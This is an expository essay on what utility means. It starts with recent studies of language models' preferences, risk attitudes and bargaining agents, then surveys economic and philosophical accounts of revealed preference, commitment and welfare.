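One way to check a person's stated preference is to see whether they will work for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried this with seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted utilities by the same forced-choice method, and these predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting.

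Next the researchers asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. They told the models that if an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving a number of lives in a given country. Each model did every task both for an outcome it had ranked highly and for one it had ranked low. Three other models then judged the pairs without knowing which outcome went with which entry.

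| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong encouragement to do well against none | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" against "you are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure has a 95 percent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6 percent, so it is indistinguishable from chance. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. The last row also shows that a promised consequence could affect the work, at least when the models' training had probably discouraged that consequence.

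These results are strong evidence that a ranking fitted to A/B answers need not work as an incentive, but weaker evidence that the ranking affects nothing. The models may have treated the sponsor as fictional, and another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, found that preferences did predict donation advice and refusals. The results also face the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, since a model might lack the goal, or might have it but not pursue it by writing a better essay. The instructions would predict the essay's quality better than the fitted utilities would.

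### What belongs to the model and what to the prompt

To learn what a model contributes, a researcher can give different models the same prompt. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. Each model had to answer with a single letter. For the seven models with public weights, the researchers read the internal score of each letter directly. A model turns these scores *u* into probabilities by the rule

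P(*i*) = *e*^(*u*ᵢ/*τ*) / Σ *e*^(*u*ⱼ/*τ*),

where *τ*, the temperature, controls how random the answer is. Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s to describe human choices, but they have to estimate the scores.

All twelve models preferred an investment that offered a higher return for less risk, and few of their rankings formed cycles. When the two investments were identical, most models strongly favoured one answer letter. This fits the idea that a fixed letter can express indifference, and it was harmless here because both letters stood for the same investment. The models failed more seriously when the researchers added a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the others. It should have been irrelevant, but it changed the relative odds of choosing each of the original two, in some models by a lot.

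Buchanan and Foster summarised each model's attitude to risk by fitting the utility function *μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²), where *μ* is the return and *σ* the standard deviation, both in percent. All twelve models were averse to risk, with *β* ranging from 0.0031 to 0.0114. The menus were the same for every model, so the differences in *β* come from the models. Suppose one investment returns 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 8 percent with a standard deviation of 25. For the model with the lowest *β*, their utilities are about 4.6 and 5.9, so it should pick the riskier one. For the model with the highest, they are about 3.6 and 0.1, so it should pick the safer one.

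The result may not carry over to an AI agent that reasons at length before it invests. Also, the internal scores in the experiment are scores for printing "A" or "B", which stand for investments only because the prompt defines them that way. The attitude to risk is easy to change, since the researchers gave one model the *β* they wanted by training it further on examples.

Consistency is harder to achieve when a model has to estimate someone else's preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examined models that read a description of a person's wishes and put dollar values on items. If a model estimates that one flat is worth $300 more a month to that person than another, it should also estimate that the person would need $300 a month in compensation to move to the less valued flat. The models' estimates were inconsistent, so a program that relies on them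 could recommend different flats depending on which estimate it used.

When people write the prompts, differences between them also affect what the agents do. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) set up a market in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that bargained for them as buyers or sellers. The outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained with each other directly, although delegating to similar agents might have been expected to make outcomes more alike.

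The researchers also matched each agent with many opponents and found that its results depended systematically on who had written its instructions. The writer mattered as much as the information and code the agents shared, and often more. Some people were better than others at getting an agent to pursue their own objectives, an ability the researchers call "machine fluency" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions*, 2025).

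A low price in this market might mean that the buyer cared a lot about money, that the buyer wrote clear instructions, or that the model bargains hard by default. A researcher could isolate the model's effect by giving the same instructions to several models. They could separate the buyers' aims from their skill at writing instructions by assigning each buyer a value for the item and paying them the difference between that value and the price.

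## Competing accounts of what utility is

Buchanan and Foster asked language models to choose between investments and could read the scores behind the answers. Nobody can read such scores in people, so economists fit utility numbers to what people do. They disagree about what those numbers describe. Some think the numbers only summarise choices, while others think they stand for something in the person's mind. A third group thinks they describe a pattern that competition would produce whatever people had in mind. An economist's view on this affects which evidence they will accept and what they recommend when someone's choices conflict.

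### Utility as a summary of choices

Paul Samuelson began the study of revealed preference in 1938 to get rid of utility, which he thought economists could not observe. But the economists who followed him developed methods for building utility functions from choices, as Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*.

The most uncompromising recent defence of this tradition is "The Case for Mindless Economics", a 2008 essay by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) identify three claims in it: that economists should test their theories only against choices, that two theories implying the same choices are the same theory, and that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of something.

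The best argument for this view is that economists and brain scientists use the same words for different things. In *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, a set of lecture slides, Pesendorfer compares two statements about risk aversion. One attributes it to fear and to the amygdala, a region of the brain. The other, from a finance text, defines a risk-averse person as someone whose utility rises more slowly as they get richer, which amounts to a claim about the gambles they will refuse. A brain scan can't refute this definition, because the definition doesn't mention the brain. Gul and Pesendorfer add that economists can test a psychological discovery on choices if it implies new ones, and can otherwise do without it.

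They don't ignore psychology. In 2001 they published a model of temptation that relies entirely on how people choose between menus:

*U*(menu) = max(*u* + *v*) − max(*v*).

Here *u* is how good a dish seems from a distance, *v* is how tempting it is at the table, and each maximum runs over the dishes on the menu. Suppose a salad has *u* = 5 and *v* = 0, and a burger has *u* = 1 and *v* = 3. A restaurant that serves only salad is worth 5 to the diner. In one that serves both, the diner still orders the salad, since 5 + 0 is more than 1 + 3, but resisting the burger lowers the meal's value by 3, to 2. This diner would pay to eat where there are no burgers, which someone who felt no temptation would never do, so the choice of restaurant reveals the temptation.

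The view has a problem when two explanations fit the same choices. In Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), the economist Noah Smith gives the example of stock market returns, which are slightly predictable over long periods. This may be because investors' dislike of risk rises and falls, or because their expectations are irrational. In the standard formula, a share's price is the expected value of *m* × *x*, where *m* depends on preferences and *x* on what investors believe the share will pay, so economists can't tell from prices alone which of the two has changed. Smith suggests asking investors what they expect. If their answers help to predict prices, economists have learned something about choices from evidence that Gul and Pesendorfer wanted to exclude.

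Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that the survey answers matter only because they predict trades, but that reply would give up their first claim to keep the second. Dietrich and List reject the second claim too, because a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. *How mindless is standard economics really?* adds that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices. But Smith accepts Gul and Pesendorfer's practical warning. Ten years after their essay first circulated, he could think of hardly any successful contribution from neuroscience to economics.

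### Preferences as states of mind

The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that a preference is a person's ranking of alternatives, all things considered. It reflects everything that influences a choice except beliefs and constraints, and it combines with beliefs to cause the choice.

Beck's strongest argument concerns mistaken beliefs. He repeats a story about Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. An economist who inferred that Sam likes wasabi would predict that he will eat another spoonful. To predict correctly, the economist has to know what Sam believed, which the choice alone doesn't show.

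Hausman also points out that people have preferences about things they can't choose. A voter prefers one candidate to another but doesn't choose who wins. A proposer in the ultimatum game prefers that the responder accept, and chooses an offer partly for that reason, but the responder decides whether to accept. If preferences were only choices, game theorists could not write down the payoffs of most games.

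*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) accepts that economists need to know how people see their options, but denies that this makes preferences mental. On this account, Sam chose "avocado cream", and the economist recorded the wrong option. Hausman answers that the objects of choice are then no longer visible in behaviour, although that visibility was supposed to be the attraction of the approach.

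Another of Thoma's examples is a problem for Hausman's own account. Someone drinks coffee one morning because they like the taste, and tea the next because they have an important meeting and want to stay calm. To make these choices consistent, an economist must rank "tea before an important meeting", "coffee on a quiet day" and many other combinations. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow as requiring the description of each option to include "everything that matters to the agent". But hardly anyone who chooses coffee at breakfast because they feel like it has such a list in mind.

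Hausman agrees that nobody has a complete ranking of this kind. He calls it an idealisation, which is harmless when the circumstances it leaves out don't affect the choice in question. This is sensible, but it means that the utility function describes an idealised version of what is in the person's mind.

Dietrich and List prefer a looser kind of mentalism called functionalism. On this view, a preference is any state that combines with beliefs to produce choices, whatever it is made of. An economist can therefore talk about preferences without knowing how the brain produces them. Hausman accepts the philosopher Francesco Guala's related point that economists can sensibly ascribe preferences to committees, animals and robots, though these preferences have different causes from a person's.

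### Stable tastes and changing prices

Gul, Pesendorfer and Hausman all allow people to want anything. George Stigler and Gary Becker thought this made behavior too easy to explain. In "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (1977), they proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and much the same from person to person. If two people behave differently, the economist should look for a difference in the prices or incomes they face. Of the well-known positions, this one relies most heavily on correcting the incentive analysis.

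To make this work, Stigler and Becker assumed that people don't want concert tickets or cigarettes as such. They want more basic things, such as the enjoyment of music, which they produce from goods, time and skill. As an invented example, suppose two people each have 10 free hours and the same utility function,

*U* = *M* + 12 × ln(*L*),

where *M* is enjoyment of music and *L* is hours spent on other leisure. An hour of listening gives the first person 1 unit of enjoyment. The second learned an instrument as a child and gets 3 units an hour. The first person does best by not listening at all, because even the last of 10 hours of other leisure adds more than 1 unit. The second does best with 6 hours of music and 4 of other leisure. Friends would say that one loves music and the other doesn't, but their tastes are identical, and enjoyment is simply cheaper for the second.

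One obvious objection is that economists can't observe musical skill directly, so a hidden skill explains no more and no less than a hidden taste. Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could prove their thesis directly. They defended it as a discipline, because an economist who has to find a cost can then look for its other effects. Becker and Kevin Murphy did this for addiction in 1988. In their model, past smoking makes present smoking more rewarding, and smokers know it, so they should cut down as soon as they hear that cigarettes will cost more next year. An economist who said only that some people like cigarettes more than others would have had no reason to look for this effect. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi tested for it in 2001, using American states that had passed a tax rise but not yet introduced it, and concluded that smokers do look ahead.

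Refusals in the ultimatum game are harder to explain this way. Responders rejected the same 8/2 split much more often when the proposer could have offered an even one, though refusing always cost them 2. Stigler and Becker could say that the responders were producing self-respect, and that accepting 2 uses up more of it when the proposer could have offered 5. Their method doesn't require the basic wants to be selfish. But an economist who says this has put self-respect into the utility function and called the insult a price, which leaves little difference between the two kinds of repair.

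### Acting on a commitment

Amartya Sen thought that all these accounts miss a kind of action. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent, although he considered most real people "impure" egoists. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen asks why Edgeworth built a theory on an assumption he believed was false. Part of the answer is that Edgeworth meant the theory for war and trade, where he thought moral feeling had little force. Sen replies that between caring about oneself and caring about everyone there are many other concerns, including loyalty to family, friends, colleagues and class, and that these loyalties affect how people bargain.

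In "Rational Fools," Amartya Sen distinguishes two ways other people can matter to someone. If the thought of strangers being tortured makes you feel sick, your concern is sympathy. If it doesn't make you worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, your concern is commitment. Sympathy fits easily into a utility function, because the other person's suffering lowers your own welfare. Acting on a commitment means choosing something you expect to leave you worse off than another available option.

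Sen illustrates the difference with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first complains that this was unfair and says he would have taken the small one. The second asks why he is complaining, since he got the small one. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he would be glad to see his friend with the large one and would have no reason to complain. His annoyance suggests he would have taken it out of manners.

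The distinction can affect predictions. Someone who gives to flood victims out of sympathy has less reason to give once the government has rebuilt the victims' houses, while someone who feels bound to contribute a fair share may give anyway. Sen also argued that nobody could run an organisation using only incentives for personal gain. An employer like the one in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, who can't measure half the job, depends on employees who will do that half without a bonus.

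Hausman replies that if a commitment affects what someone chooses, it already counts in their ranking of alternatives, all things considered, so acting on it still satisfies a preference. Sen objects that one ranking then serves too many purposes, since economists use it to describe what people choose, what is good for them, and sometimes what they think is right. He proposes rankings of rankings, which can describe a smoker who prefers a cigarette now but wishes to have different preferences.

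Much of this dispute is over the word "preference". Hausman agrees that people may prefer something without thinking it better for themselves, as when someone wants a party to win an election that won't affect them. So both philosophers deny that "she chose it" implies "it was good for her", an inference many economists make when they recommend a policy.

### Results that nobody intended

The remaining account develops the as-if defence of economic man and drops the question of what people want. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, whether or not its assumptions are realistic. A tree's leaves grow as if each were trying to get as much sunlight as possible, and firms that survive competition may behave as if they maximised profit.

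Becker took the idea further in a 1962 paper on irrational behaviour. Suppose many shoppers each have $12 and pick at random from all the combinations of apples and bread that use up the money. If apples cost $1, a shopper can buy from 0 to 12, and the average is 6. If the price rises to $2, nobody can buy more than 6, and the average falls to 3. It falls partly because the shoppers are now poorer. But even if each gets another $6, enough to buy the old average basket at the new prices, the average is only 4.5 apples. Total demand responds to the price much as textbook theory predicts, even though none of the shoppers has preferences.

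In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder let computer programs trade by making random bids and offers. The programs captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, as long as they could not trade at a loss.

Incentives can work in several ways. The social theorist Jon Elster distinguishes deliberate choice, reinforcement (doing more of what turned out well without intending to) and selection. A forum essay applies the distinction to people who are paid per view for their online videos. Some of them naturally write more sensational titles, and they get more views, money and influence. Sensational titles become more common even if nobody changes their style for money. Imitation has a similar effect when newcomers copy whoever seems to be doing well. The economist David Friedman gives a more ordinary example in his textbook *Price Theory*. Someone who walks to work every day can discover the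 shortest route by trial and error without knowing any geometry.

This account explains why the self-interested agent model often works in competitive markets and suggests where the model will fail. A shop that sells its goods for half of what they cost soon closes, but nothing comparable happens to people who vote, tip waiters in distant cities or refuse $2 from a stranger. Selection also works slowly and on groups, so it is little help in predicting what one person will do next week, or what anyone will do just after the rules change.

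### The argument that utility needs interpretation

These positions disagree about what utility is, but all of them require someone to connect the formula to a real situation. *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2022) describes this step by distinguishing a conceptual framework from a theory. A framework, such as "agents maximise expected utility", is a formal structure that leaves open which real things its terms refer to. It becomes a theory when someone adds, for example, that utility depends only on the agent's own material rewards and that markets clear. A model is even more specific. One example is Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's 1982 model of an exchange economy, in which differences in information alone never lead people to trade.

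The argument about interpretation takes up only a footnote. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. "State", "act", "outcome" and "utility" are terms in a formal structure, and the structure does not determine what they refer to.
2. An observation can contradict a claim only if the claim is about something observable.
3. So nobody can refute expected utility until someone specifies the states, the outcomes, the acts and what may enter the utility function.
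4. Revealed preference does not escape the problem, because its tests compare choices made in different circumstances and assume that the same preferences lay behind them.

Suppose the forecast gives a 90 percent chance of rain, and a commuter leaves the umbrella at home. Let staying dry without an umbrella have a utility of 10, staying dry with one 8, and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 8 and leaving it has 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the commuter's choice violates expected utility theory. But if utility also depends on looking fussy in front of colleagues, and this lowers the utility of taking the umbrella by 8, then taking it has an expected utility of 0 and the commuter was right to leave it. The commuter may also have missed the forecast and not expected rain. Expected utility theory by itself is compatible with either explanation.

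Economists never use the bare structure. They customarily read outcomes as sums of money or baskets of goods, which is why so many of them saw Allais's lotteries as a refutation. This supports the argument, though one could raise it as an objection to the first step. Allais's choices refuted expected utility over sums of money but not a version in which regret counts as part of the outcome, which economists had to test separately.

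The second step seems beyond dispute, and the third follows from the first two.

Sen had already given reasons for the fourth in 1977. Someone who buys fish on Monday and meat on Tuesday at the same prices may like variety, in which case the proper unit is the week's meals, not each purchase. Over a longer period, tastes may change, and an observer will struggle to tell a change in taste from an inconsistency. Still, economists can often make it safe to assume constant preferences. Andreoni and Miller, for example, asked students all their questions about sharing money in a single experiment. To blame a contradiction on changing tastes, a critic would have to believe that a student's generosity had shifted between questions.

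The argument therefore succeeds, but it doesn't show that utility theory has no content, as people sometimes conclude. That would follow only if economists always picked the interpretation after seeing the choice. An economist who assumes beforehand that the commuter cares only about staying dry can be proved wrong by what the commuter does. Broome's rule limits the interpretations in another way, by allowing only those differences between outcomes that could justify a preference.

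The distinction between framework and theory also helps explain a disagreement that Sen expected among economists. He thought a poll would find some who believed rational choice theory is unfalsifiable, some who believed it is falsifiable but not yet falsified, and some who believed it is plainly false. They could all be right if the first group means the framework, the second a theory of how shoppers respond to prices, and the third a theory that players in the ultimatum game are narrowly self-interested.

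### Whether other sciences have the same problem

Physicists have to interpret their formulas too. Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, predicts nothing until someone says what the forces are. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravity implied. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found one. Einstein explained the oddity in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. An economist faced with a puzzle can correct the incentive analysis, as Le Verrier did with the forces on Uranus, or change the utility function, which is closer to what Einstein did.

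Economics therefore shares the need for interpretation with other sciences. It is weaker because an interpretation that works in one setting often fails in the next. Astronomers who know a planet's mass can calculate its pull on anything nearby. By contrast, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann used some games to measure how much each person disliked inequality, and the measurements were a poor guide to what the same person did in other games.

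Gilboa and colleagues doubt that the predictions of behavioural economics are clearly more accurate than those of the classical theory, partly because a theory that allows for more kinds of behaviour rules out fewer. They think economists keep theories that predict poorly partly because those theories have other uses, such as showing that some behaviour is compatible with standard assumptions.

Another use is to find gaps in arguments. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *Economics*, propose that a theory predicts an outcome only if the outcome follows from every plausible way of modelling the situation. If it follows from only some of them, economists can still use the theory to show that an argument for the outcome is incomplete. Suppose a government plans a $1 tax on a product that sells a million units a year, and expects to raise $1 million. An economist who can't predict how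 far sales will fall can still point out that the tax will raise that much only if sales don't fall at all.

Under this rule, economists never had a prediction about the Haifa fine, because plausible models disagree about its effect. Lateness falls in a model where parents already know the worst that can happen, but rises in one where the fine reassures them. An economist could only have warned the owners that the argument "lateness will cost more, so there will be less of it" was incomplete, which would have been useful advice. But the rule requires someone to judge which models are plausible, and an economist who allows enough motives will have no predictions left.

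### Whose choices count when they conflict

Someone who sets taxes often has to decide what utility means, though a forecaster can sometimes leave the question open. Gruber and Kőszegi showed that smokers who struggle with self-control would cut down before an announced tax rise, just like the rational smokers in Becker and Murphy's model. But if smokers act against their own long-run wishes, a tax can help them by making it easier to stop. Gruber and Kőszegi estimated that this justifies a tax at least a dollar a pack higher than the rational model does.

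Gul and Pesendorfer would object to the reasoning behind the extra dollar. They define welfare by choice, so an outcome is better for someone if they would choose it, and they regard any other standard as a recommendation that people change their preferences. On Noahpinion, Smith replies that adopting their definition is a moral opinion too. Even if we share that opinion, the definition doesn't settle which outcome is better when a person chooses one thing today and the opposite tomorrow.

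Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to continue using choices in 2008 and 2009. They describe each situation by its menu and by an "ancillary condition", a feature that may affect the choice but should not matter to someone judging the person's welfare, such as whether they order lunch a day ahead. Their rule is that *x* is better than *y* for a person if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is also available, under any condition. For example:

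| | Salad or burger | Salad or stale sandwich | Burger or stale sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a day ahead | Salad | Salad | Burger |
| Ordering at the counter | Burger | Salad | Burger |

The salad and the burger are both better than the stale sandwich, but the rule does not rank the salad against the burger because the person's choices conflict. The rule also applies to prices. Suppose someone would pay at most $3 for a mug but would not sell it for less than $7. Under the rule, buying the mug for $2 makes them better off and buying it for $8 makes them worse off, but the rule does not determine whether buying it for between $3 and $7 makes them better or worse off.

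As an economist considers more conditions, they find more conflicts between choices and can reach fewer verdicts. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow some choices to be set aside. They give the example of an American in London who looks left, sees no traffic and steps in front of a truck coming from the right. Nobody should infer that this person wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel would accept evidence from psychology or neuroscience that someone had misperceived the options, but only to decide which choices count.

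Other economists go further and try to work out what a person would choose without any errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, defend an objection to this approach against Hausman. They had argued in a longer paper that economists who "purify" preferences in this way picture each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. But no psychological theory gives a reason to expect consistent preferences underneath. Suppose a cafeteria customer picks whichever of cake and fruit is at the front. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, the customer might still feel more like cake when they see it first, and good reasoning doesn't determine which they should want.

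This objection is strong against anyone who treats inconsistency itself as proof of error. It is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel's treatment of the pedestrian, who had a false belief about the traffic that a bystander could have corrected by shouting. The cafeteria customer has no false belief, and, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued about goals in general, we can't tell from the choices alone which of them is the mistake. Asking the customer on a quiet afternoon only adds another choice under another condition, and someone still has to decide whether it should outweigh the others.

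In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden argues that economists should value people's opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their preferences are inconsistent. By this standard, a cafeteria that offers both cake and fruit is better than one that offers only fruit. The standard avoids ranking one choice above another, but it is hard to reconcile with Gul and Pesendorfer's diner, who would pay for a shorter menu. Sugden suspects that fewer people want to restrict themselves than behavioural economists believe. A cafeteria could test this by offering customers the option to order a day ahead, with no changes allowed at the counter, and counting how many accept.
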